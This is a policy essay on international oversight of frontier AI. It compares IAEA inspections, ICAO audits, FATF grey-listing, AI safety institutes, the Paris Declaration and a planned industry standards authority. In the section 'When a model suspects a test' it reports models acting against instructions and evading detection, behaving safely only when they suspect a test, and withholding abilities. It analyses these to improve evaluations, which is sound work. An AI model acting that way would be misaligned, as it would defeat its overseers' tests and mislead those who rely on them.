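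An agency could apply this measure to every model that predicts text, whatever hardware the developer used. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate and published the company's own figures, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. He also thought it was easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks.

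This last objection is serious for biological weapons, because a developer could keep its model's perplexity above the limit, then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at guiding a beginner through laboratory work. The text that inspectors used would also have to stay secret, like the questions in other tests.

None of these quantities indicates danger as reliably as a kilogram of plutonium, which is dangerous whoever holds it and does not become more powerful as techniques improve. They are better suited to selecting models for closer examination than to judging which ones are safe.

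### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

A closer examination produces evidence that a developer may want to keep private. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

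The finding matters for any treaty that relies on computing thresholds, because rapid research progress can quickly make a threshold obsolete. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers' work. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

Anthropic's reason is fair, because if the evidence explained how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the race a treaty was meant to slow. Access also had clear value, since METR concluded in a separate review that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But the company chose what the public could see, and a government that distrusted METR or Anthropic would have little to check.

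The IAEA gives its detailed findings to member states in confidence, which lets governments examine them but does not keep them secret for long. Reuters quoted the agency's confidential report on Iran the day it went out. Leaks from AI inspections could do more harm than the embarrassment caused by a leak about an enrichment plant, because a leaked training method could help every competitor.

The Additional Protocol's rules on "managed access" are a more useful precedent. A state may cover equipment or restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, as long as the agency can still answer its question, if necessary by other means. An AI inspector might confirm how much computing a run used without reading the code. This would only partly work for METR's subject, the pace of a company's research, because the evidence of that pace is in the details of how the company does the research.

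### Objections to the comparison

Unlike uranium, software is easy to copy. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not show a loss. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely for related reasons. He told Lenta.ru (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026) that verifying a comprehensive ban is almost technically impossible, given the secrecy of advanced work and the number of users.

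Belfield replies that frontier training, unlike the finished model, needs enormous and visible equipment. Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, similarly thinks the difficulties could become manageable if inspectors focus on hardware and governments develop the methods early. They are probably right about the largest training runs. Their answer does not help once others have the weights, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. An inspectorate would therefore have to check security before and during training.

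Private companies need not be an obstacle to an AI equivalent, since they already run many of the nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects. The state signs the agreement, makes its companies keep accounts of their nuclear material and guarantees inspectors access. Unlike electricity companies, AI developers know much more about their technology than most governments do, so a state that only forwarded its developers' reports would add very little.

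A harder problem is what each side would get from a treaty. States gave up nuclear weapons under the NPT in return for civil technology, promises of disarmament and some assurance that their neighbours would do the same. Belfield proposes offering access to chips and a share of AI's benefits. That could attract countries that import chips, but the United States has less to gain because it makes or controls much of the technology.

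In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like.

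Belfield answers that China is already cut off from advanced chips, and that his proposed agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. This is better than what China is offered now, but China may still see it as similar to the Baruch Plan, because its rivals would control the chips and decide who deserves them.

The NPT's unequal treatment of states fits AI particularly badly. The five recognised nuclear powers accept safeguards only under voluntary agreements, at selected facilities, and can withdraw material from safeguards, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and have safeguards only on particular items. The system mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency modelled on it would mostly inspect countries without frontier developers and largely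 exempt the United States and China.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model in this respect because it imposes the same duties on every party. Its inspectors have monitored the destruction of American and Russian weapons and visited commercial chemical plants. But no state has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another.

### Grossi's doubts

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in July 2026 that he was not a great supporter of what some people call AI governance. In РИА Новости's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he argued that the world of algorithms is too complex for anyone to put developments in Russia, China and the United States "into one bag" and pretend to govern them. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria and said he was generally optimistic about AI.

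Grossi would work with the leading companies to obtain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with Rosatom, Russia's nuclear corporation. His experience deserves weight, and companies would have to help design any useful inspection. However, Rosatom belongs to a state that has signed agreements with the IAEA, while a private developer's guarantee has no such backing unless a government makes it binding.

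His doubts also apply most strongly to a body that tries to govern all of AI. An inspectorate for a few dozen large data centres and the models trained in them would have a much smaller task, closer to his own agency's.

### What an inspectorate would need

Governments would need a treaty that specifies the response to a breach. They should not leave that response to the Security Council, where the United States or China could veto any measure against itself. A better rule might follow the model of the Iran sanctions, with the penalty taking effect automatically unless members vote to stop it. For example, chip exports to a state could end 60 days after inspectors reported that it had refused access. The treaty would also have to fund the people who track the chips and to protect their mandate from a veto.

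There is little time to negotiate an AI equivalent, and Belfield points out that the IAEA did not have its model for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s, 13 years after the agency was founded. Negotiators could save time by agreeing first on the duty to admit inspectors and leaving the thresholds to an annex.

Inspectors would also need more than one measure. A chip registry could show where a large training run might take place, and a computing threshold could trigger an inspection. Inspectors could use perplexity as a cross-check, since an unexpectedly low score might indicate better methods or undeclared training. The decision about a model should then depend on tests of what it can do, such as the trial with beginners.

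National laws would have to give inspectors access to companies, including models they use only internally. Inspectors should have managed access to evidence that the public cannot see. A small panel with members from rival states could read the redacted material on secure premises and report whether it supports the published conclusions. Companies would resist this, and some secrets might still leak, but developers can currently withhold the most useful evidence from everyone except evaluators they have agreed to admit.

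Finally, the treaty would have to cover the United States and China from the beginning, on equal terms. Some of the proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* suggest that a treaty between two states may be more feasible at first than a global one. Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missile sites under bilateral treaties for decades. An American-Chinese agreement could start with notice of the largest training runs and remote checks on a few data centres, then admit other countries with frontier developers once the methods worked.

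## ICAO and FATF, where non-compliance costs market access

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal with 193 member states, writes aviation standards and audits how well governments enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of about 40 members with its secretariat in Paris, does the same for measures against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Neither body can fine a company, but other governments and private banks act on what they publish. A country can turn away a foreign airline or distrust a foreign bank without the Security Council's permission, so a veto cannot block these responses as it can block the punishment for a nuclear breach.

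### ICAO standards and the right to differ

ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, most of them in annexes to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that founded the agency. Experts from governments and industry draft them. The ICAO Council, made up of 36 states elected by the full membership every three years, then adopts each standard by a two-thirds vote. The process from first proposal to adoption usually takes about two years.

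A new standard takes effect unless more than half of the members register their disapproval, which ICAO says has not happened in over 70 years. A single state can still opt out, but Article 38 of the convention requires it to tell ICAO immediately about any difference between its own rules or practices and the standard. After the Council adopted new helicopter standards on 18 March 2024, ICAO asked members to notify it of any disapproval before 22 July and any differences before 28 October (*Adoption of Amendment 25 to Annex 6, Part III*, 2024).

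A country may legally declare a difference from an ICAO standard, but other governments can then use the declaration to identify which of its licences and certificates they may refuse. Under Article 33, countries must recognise one another's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if these meet ICAO's minimum standards.

The system also depends on governments knowing where their own rules differ from ICAO's standards, and a government that declares no differences may not have checked. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that only a little over 60% of audited states had an effective system for finding and notifying differences.

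An AI treaty could use the same method to update tests without waiting for every parliament to ratify each change. But a country that hosts a frontier developer could then opt out of the biological-weapons test, the standard that matters most. The treaty would need to list a few standards that no country can opt out of. ICAO's rules of the air are a precedent, since they apply over the high seas without exceptions.

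### How ICAO scores a government

Since 1999, ICAO's audit programme has examined governments and left them to inspect airlines. In the period to 2024, the auditors used a list of 790 questions, such as whether a country's law gives inspectors access to aircraft and whether the inspectors have enough training. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. If 700 questions apply and the country answers 490 satisfactorily, its score is 70%. If the government then corrects 105 failings, the score rises to 85%.

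The average score was 69% in 2025, according to ICAO. The agency's figures for 159 states show where progress has been slow.

| What the auditors examine | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation laws | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Continuing inspections | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| Overall | 62.5% | 68.7% |

Governments are much better at passing aviation laws than at making airlines and airports correct their faults. The same would probably be true of AI regulation, since a legislature can require a test long before anyone in the country is competent to judge one.

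Scores can improve quickly. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported that Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026. But the second figure came from a validation mission, in which ICAO checks whether a government has corrected earlier failings, so the score was much more likely to rise than to fall. Scores rose in 50 of the repeat full audits between 2014 and 2024, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15, so good oversight evidently does not last without continuing effort.

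The audits are also infrequent. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audit activities in 2025, and at that rate ICAO would need almost ten years to reach every member once. ICAO is considering whether old results should expire, and audit results for frontier AI would have to expire within months.

### Thailand's downgrade and recovery

ICAO publishes the scores, and other governments decide what to do about them. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, independently assesses foreign regulators against ICAO standards and places each country in Category 1 if it meets them or Category 2 if it doesn't. Airlines from a Category 2 country may not start new services to the United States, and American airlines may not put their own flight codes on those airlines' flights. The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006, and it can ban a single airline or every airline that a government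 oversees.

Thailand shows how these penalties work. ICAO audited the country in January 2015 and found serious weaknesses in how its regulator certified airlines. Within months, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO published a formal warning in June, and the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 in December. The EU looked at the same problems that month but banned no Thai airline.

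Thailand replaced its aviation department with a new regulator, which recertified the airlines under stricter procedures. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025, more than nine years after the downgrade.

The pressure worked, and the government rebuilt its regulator within a few years of the audit. It helped that Thailand depends heavily on tourism and that the restrictions in Asia affected routes its airlines were using. The American downgrade probably mattered less, since Thai Airways had already ended its last route to the United States. The case also shows that governments can draw different conclusions from the same findings, which makes penalties hard to predict.

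Some countries need help more than pressure. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and three other countries donated courses. This help resolved ICAO's safety concern, but the EU kept its ban on Kyrgyz airlines for years afterwards.

Flying has become far safer under this system, though better aircraft also account for much of the improvement. A high average standard of oversight still does not rule out a rare disaster, which is a warning for AI. Fatal accidents on scheduled commercial flights fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people.

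### FATF's recommendations and lists

The G7 countries founded FATF in 1989 without a treaty. Its members are mostly large economies, plus two regional organisations, and they decide by consensus. *International AI Institutions* notes that such small clubs can often set policy faster because their members already broadly agree. FATF's 40 recommendations are formally non-binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, most through regional bodies linked to FATF.

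Experts from other countries carry out each "mutual evaluation". They rate a country's laws against the 40 recommendations and separately judge how well it achieves 11 outcomes, such as prosecuting money launderers. A country with poor ratings normally gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, FATF may put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. FATF puts the most serious cases, such as Iran and North Korea, on its "black list" and asks all countries to take extra precautions against them.

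Grey-listing carries no formal sanction, but banks check customers from a listed country more closely, which takes time and money, and some banks stop dealing with them. In 2021 Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Collin, Cook and Soramäki had earlier found a smaller effect in interbank payment data, a fall of up to 10% in the number of payments listed countries received from abroad. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no general effect on international bank flows. The effect is hard to isolate because a country with weak controls may also be losing investors for other reasons. Finance ministers still work hard to get their countries off the list, so they at least believe that listing does harm.

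Critics say that many countries comply mainly on paper. The share of countries with satisfactory laws and regulations rose from 36% to 76% between 2012 and 2022, but FATF's own review found much weaker results in practice. FATF rates laws and results separately, which at least makes this gap visible. An AI body should do the same, because a single score could let a government make up for weak enforcement with well-drafted laws.

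The complaint about representation is harder to answer. About 40 FATF members write rules for some 200 countries and territories, and the poorer ones can lose banking services under rules they had little part in writing. Members are sometimes listed too, as South Africa was from February 2023 to October 2025. But FATF has never listed the United States, despite rating it non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership in 2016. One technical reason is that listing depends on a country's ratings as a whole. But even if the United States were listed, banks around the world would probably not treat it as they treat a small grey-listed economy.

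### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) combines features of both systems. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries ("jurisdictions") and leave the supervision of developers to national regulators. To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and the capacity to enforce them. One version would require a country to license large training projects, the companies that run them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

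Member states would penalize uncertified countries through their own laws. They would ban imports of products that rely on AI from those countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to them. Belfield's chip agreement relies only on restricting exports, so it puts little pressure on a country that makes its own chips. The import ban would put pressure on such a country by threatening its foreign sales.

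In a stronger version, a country would have to enact these trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. Governments often hesitate to punish a trading partner because each hopes others will bear the cost, but under this rule a government that failed to act would risk losing its own market access. Trager and colleagues admit that such an agreement would be harder to launch and could collapse if one important market left. They also cite research in which treaties with trade or finance provisions were more likely than others to achieve their aims.

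The restrictions would probably comply with trade law. The WTO's agreements on goods and services both allow measures that protect life, health or essential security, as long as they are not arbitrary or disguised protectionism. Members would therefore have to apply the same test to their own developers.

### A host country that does not enforce the test

Suppose a certified country's law requires the biological-weapons test, but its regulator lets a local developer release a model after a quick set of written questions, without the required trial with beginners. The proposal doesn't specify the exact procedure, but the case might go as follows.

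1. The organisation's auditors ask for the records of recent releases. The law gets a good rating, but the regulator cannot show that it checked the test or was prepared to stop the release, so enforcement gets a poor one.
2. The government has 90 days to correct this. It can ask for technical help, or have the organisation monitor the developer on its behalf, a service that Trager and colleagues intend for countries without enough experts.
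3. If the government does nothing, the country loses its certificate. Member states stop imports of products that use its AI, and their companies stop shipping chips to it.
4. The country regains the certificate after a proper test of the model and a new audit of the regulator.

The developer would lose its customers in member states, but so would every other AI company in the country, including those that had done the test properly. The penalty would be unfair to those companies, but it would give them a strong reason to press their government to act. The EU can ban a single airline, which suggests a better first step. Members could exclude only the untested model, then decertify the country if its regulator still did not act.

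Enforcement would be much harder than in aviation. Airport staff can identify which airline is landing, but customs officers cannot see which model helped write a piece of software or answers a company's customers. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Members would have to require sellers to disclose the models behind their products, and punish those that make false statements.

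The penalty might also come too late, because thousands of people could use the model or download its weights within 90 days. The organisation should therefore require regulators to file a summary of the test results before each release, so that it can spot a missing summary while the model is still in the laboratory.

### The United States and China

Losing market access is a serious threat to a country that needs other countries' markets more than they need its products. Members would have little leverage over the United States or China. If they decertified the United States, they would lose the American models their own companies depend on, and they could hardly withhold chips from a country that controls much of the supply. China has a large domestic market and is building its own chip industry. Decertification would worry a developer that earns 60% of its revenue in member countries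 but barely affect one that earns 5% there.

Trager and colleagues recognise that the interests of powerful states diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. They suggest reserving board seats for the leading AI countries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. National regulators would deal with developers, so neither the United States nor China would have to let foreign officials into its companies' laboratories. The two governments also share some interests, such as preventing a catastrophe and keeping dangerous models away from smaller groups that could threaten them. If a global agreement proved too difficult, a smaller group of countries could begin and admit others later.

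These are good reasons for the two governments to join, but they do not explain who would enforce a decision against either of them. The organisation would also depend on the American and Chinese regulators for much of what it knew about their own countries' companies.

A smaller group could still stop a developer from moving to a country with weak rules and selling to everyone else from there. This would matter more as dangerously capable AI became cheaper to build and more countries gained their own developers. But until both major powers accept the same test, certification is better suited to containing the problem than to controlling its main source.

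Chip controls would be the hardest part for China to accept. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose contributors are mostly from Chinese institutions, argues that export controls and "technological blockades" have made countries less willing to cooperate, and calls for a system centred on the United Nations. One of its two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, also co-wrote the certification proposal, so the two camps have some contact. Trager and colleagues treat export controls as optional, so negotiators could begin with import rules, which would apply equally to American and Chinese models.

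### What ISO, ASTM and the IAEA could borrow

Microsoft argues that governments should focus more on which institutional functions AI needs than on which institution it most resembles. Several features of ICAO and FATF could work in other bodies, but most would need legal authority that those bodies do not have.

ISO could borrow the declaration of differences by having its national bodies list where their country's rules for testing AI depart from the international standard. These lists would help developers, and would help regulators decide whose test results to trust. ISO could request them under its existing powers. But some national bodies are private associations that cannot speak for their governments, so a binding duty to declare differences would require a treaty.

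ASTM could write the AI equivalent of ICAO's audit questions, a method for judging whether a national regulator enforces the biological-weapons test. ASTM would need no new authority to publish the method, but auditors would need each government's consent to use it, and every importing country would need a law linking market access to the results.

In nuclear safety, the IAEA could replace reviews by invitation with regular audits and published scores. ICAO's members agreed to universal audits through an Assembly resolution, and each state then signed a memorandum with ICAO. The IAEA's members could probably start the same way, without amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Auditing AI regulators would be a much bigger step, because the IAEA's Statute is about atomic energy. Two-thirds of the members voting in the General Conference would have to approve an amendment to the Statute, and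 two-thirds of all members would then have to accept it.

A new body might be quicker. Governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in just over a month in 1944, and FATF needed only a decision by the G7. Trager and colleagues think that countries could settle the structure of an AI organisation within six months of a summit and leave the standards until later. That is optimistic given the divisions between the major powers, but a group of willing governments could at least begin auditing one another's AI regulators without waiting for a treaty.

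## AI safety institutes and the companies' planned standards authority

Governments that want to audit one another's AI regulators will need people who can test a frontier model. Most of these people work for AI safety institutes, private evaluators or the developers, and few work for ISO, ASTM or the IAEA. OpenAI has proposed setting international standards through the institutes and is also planning a new standards body with Google and Anthropic.

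### Testers without legal powers

Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, and Japan founded one in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government bodies that work on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. They mainly test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also research test methods, write guidelines and bring governments and companies together. The EU's AI Office does some of the same work, but it can also demand documents and fine developers.

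Without such powers, an institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, as developers often do. The law professor Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, recounts that Britain's institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a single technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question) and published the result. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, who examines a company's procedures, would probably have missed the jailbreak. But the institute could not have required OpenAI to hand over the model or delay its launch.

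Araujo and colleagues also report complaints that the institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies and that their closeness to industry might affect their impartiality. The second complaint is more serious, because an institute that publishes a result embarrassing to a company may get less access to its next model.

The international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is not based on a treaty, so it cannot require members to run tests or developers to submit to them.

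Members have run joint tests, mainly to learn whether different teams can get comparable results. ASTM requires this kind of evidence for its statements of precision and bias. In the 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1, including its performance in several languages. In a 2025 exercise, members tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in three areas: leaks of sensitive data, fraud and cybersecurity.

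### Fort's three groups of countries

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) argues that the institutes are well placed to help write standards because they have technical staff and the standing of a government body. She compares three groups of countries that could do the work together, judging each on how quickly it could respond to changes in AI, how widely others would accept its standards, and how much expertise it has.

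| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A broad membership like that of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how a model works inside |

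The Seoul Declaration had 11 signatories, ten countries and the EU, far fewer than the ministerial statement at the same summit. They could agree on a threshold fairly quickly because they had similar views on how much risk to accept. But a threshold needs wide acceptance more than most standards do. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. A limit agreed only by the Seoul signatories would not have stopped that release, whatever the model could do.

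The Seoul group has also become less like-minded since 2024, as the American government has turned against most international rules on AI. Fort's ratings for speed may therefore be too high now.

Fort says the institutes could take part in all three groups and keep their work consistent, and she does not ask governments to choose one. Taking part in all three is sensible because a small group can draft and test a method before a larger one votes on it. Fort adds that ISO relies partly on income from selling documents but the institutes do not, so they could publish their methods for free.

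People who favor starting with a broad membership worry less about speed. In July 2026, 170 countries took part in a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's technology minister, calls for a common UN baseline that draws on existing frameworks, including ISO and NIST standards, and for a trust fund to pay for poorer countries' participation. Such a baseline could establish what every country should expect of a developer. But a group this large would be poorly suited to working out how to test a model's knowledge of pathogens, since most of the 170 countries have nobody who could judge the proposed tests.

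### Whether the institutes should write standards

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making Britain's institute an independent technical body that has no regulatory powers and promotes the international standardisation of safety tools. On this view, the institutes would do the scientific work and others would set the standards. This split makes sense because developers share unreleased models more readily with an institute that cannot punish them, and because an institute that both wrote and ran a test would be slow to admit that the test was bad.

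The institutes already write documents that work much like standards. According to NIST, the American centre published a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* in late 2026 and invited comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the US government's current term for AI.) Uplift is the extra ability a model gives its user, and the trial with beginners in the biological-weapons test measures it.

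The institutes should write the test methods, at least for now, because they have the expertise and can keep dangerous test questions confidential. The older standards bodies are more useful once several institutes have used a method and compared their results. ISO can then put the finished text to a vote under its new adoption process. If the institutes sent every early idea to SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, the committee would spend years on methods that the institutes had already abandoned.

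### When a model suspects a test

A well-written test method can still fail if a model behaves differently while being tested. In September 2026 the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio warned the UN Security Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Such a model might behave well whenever it detected signs of a test.

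This would make a simple pass mark hard to interpret. Suppose a standard allows unsafe behaviour in at most 1% of scenarios, and a model is tested on 100. In 96 of them, it suspects a test and behaves safely. In the other four, it suspects nothing and behaves unsafely once. Its overall rate is 1%, so it passes, but its rate when it suspects nothing is 25%, which may be the better guide to how it will act for customers.

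A better standard would require testers to report how often the model suspected it was being tested, and would apply the pass mark only to the remaining cases. This would require many more test scenarios. If testers see no unsafe behaviour in 300 independent cases, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If the model suspects nothing in only 4% of scenarios, they would need about 7,500 scenarios to collect 300 such cases. Even then, testers might fail to detect some of the model's suspicions, and the unsuspected cases might be easier than the rest.

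Tests of ability have a related weakness, because a model that detects signs of a test could withhold abilities and score below the limit for help with biological weapons. Testers can reduce this risk by training the model further on the task to bring out hidden abilities, and a standard should set how much of this training they must do. It should also make every pass provisional and require the developer to monitor the model after release, since no laboratory can fully reproduce ordinary use.

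### The American centre and its instructions

The American institute matters most to any international plan because most of the leading developers are American. It has changed its name twice. In June 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the president ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

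According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI is the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards, and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as biological and chemical weapons. It also represents American interests abroad. It is instructed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to work with NIST staff to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

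The technical part of this mandate is close to what an international testing system needs. The instruction about dominance is a serious obstacle, because a foreign government could reasonably doubt that a body under such orders would write a neutral test. CAISI is also small. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) puts its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the US drug regulator spends on overseeing medicines.

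In October the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The move could give testing more weight inside the government, but it would put the officials closer to political pressure.

President Trump has rejected international control of AI, saying in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology, according to Kornbluh. His administration has been more willing to discuss AI incidents. On the weekend of 19 and 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of incidents that threatened national security.

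### OpenAI's proposal and the Paris Declaration

OpenAI published its own proposal the following Monday. According to *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* (Curi, 2026), it recommended that AI safety institutes around the world help set standards through the American centre. It also recommended shared measures for classifying incidents and for tracking, reporting and responding to alignment problems. These measures would cover incidents both during testing and after release.

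Standards for incidents are a good place to begin, because Fort had matched incident plans to a group that included both the United States and China, and Bessent and He had just discussed that subject. Requiring standards to pass through CAISSI is harder to defend, because China would be adopting the work of an agency whose task is to secure American dominance. Other countries would more easily accept a shared secretariat, or one that rotated between the institutes.

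On 23 September, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for common standards. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments, Xinhua reported.

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a joint text produced by a French initiative. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere.

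They made three main commitments:

- They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with common technical standards. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and they recognise that the institutes' network can help make results comparable.
- They accept responsibility according to their role. Developers will disclose what their models can do and the known risks. They will also build ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use.
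- They will share information about serious incidents and work on early warnings. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The shutdown commitment is stronger than most voluntary promises because it applies to unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. A standard format for results would also be an improvement, since customers and regulators cannot easily compare companies' own reports.

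Other commitments have generous exceptions. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that already limits outside access could argue that it need not change anything. The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which could matter a great deal where such standards exist but adds little elsewhere. The signatories set no deadline and named nobody to check compliance.

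Britain, France and Japan had not signed the Call for Control when it appeared, so the Declaration brought three important governments into a similar effort. The United States and China signed neither text. Google, Meta and xAI were also missing from the Paris list. Google's absence is awkward because it is one of the three companies that want to found a standards body.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

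The idea for the planned standards authority came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026 he proposed an American-led organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US body that oversees stockbrokers. Developers would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He hoped the organisation would be working by the end of the year.

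Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed the plan, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei preferred a federal agency like the FAA, with the power from its first day to block a release. Within days the White House was reviewing its own FINRA-style proposal, which Bessent had helped develop, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.

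The plan no longer included a role for the government after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported that the three companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

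*AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, has the fullest account of the planned authority's functions. The authority would write voluntary standards for safety and security, support outside testing before release, make rules for how companies report incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also decide which models count as frontier models. The companies were still discussing who could join, whether the authority would test models itself, and how it would divide the work with existing regulators and institutes.

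The latest detailed reports date from late September, when the working group was considering candidates for chief executive. Earlier that month, OpenAI publicly confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, but most of the details come from unnamed sources.

### What FINRA has and the plan lacks

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that it writes and enforces rules, monitors the markets for manipulation and licenses people who work in the securities industry. Much of its power comes from American law, which generally requires firms that trade securities with the public to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules and can review its penalties.

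| | FINRA | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers that deal with the public | No legal duty to join; eligibility undecided |
| Government supervision | The SEC | None |
| Who checks compliance | FINRA's own examiners | Outside testers and auditors; its own testing under discussion |
| What follows a breach | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Not specified |

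A broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public. If the AI authority expelled a developer for releasing a model that had failed the biological-weapons test, the developer could still legally sell the model, though customers might trust it less.

Compulsory membership also makes industry funding safer. Brokers cannot easily leave FINRA over a decision they dislike, so FINRA can rule against them with little risk of losing their funding. The AI authority would begin with three dominant founders and might not survive if one of them left, and its staff would know this when judging a founder's model.

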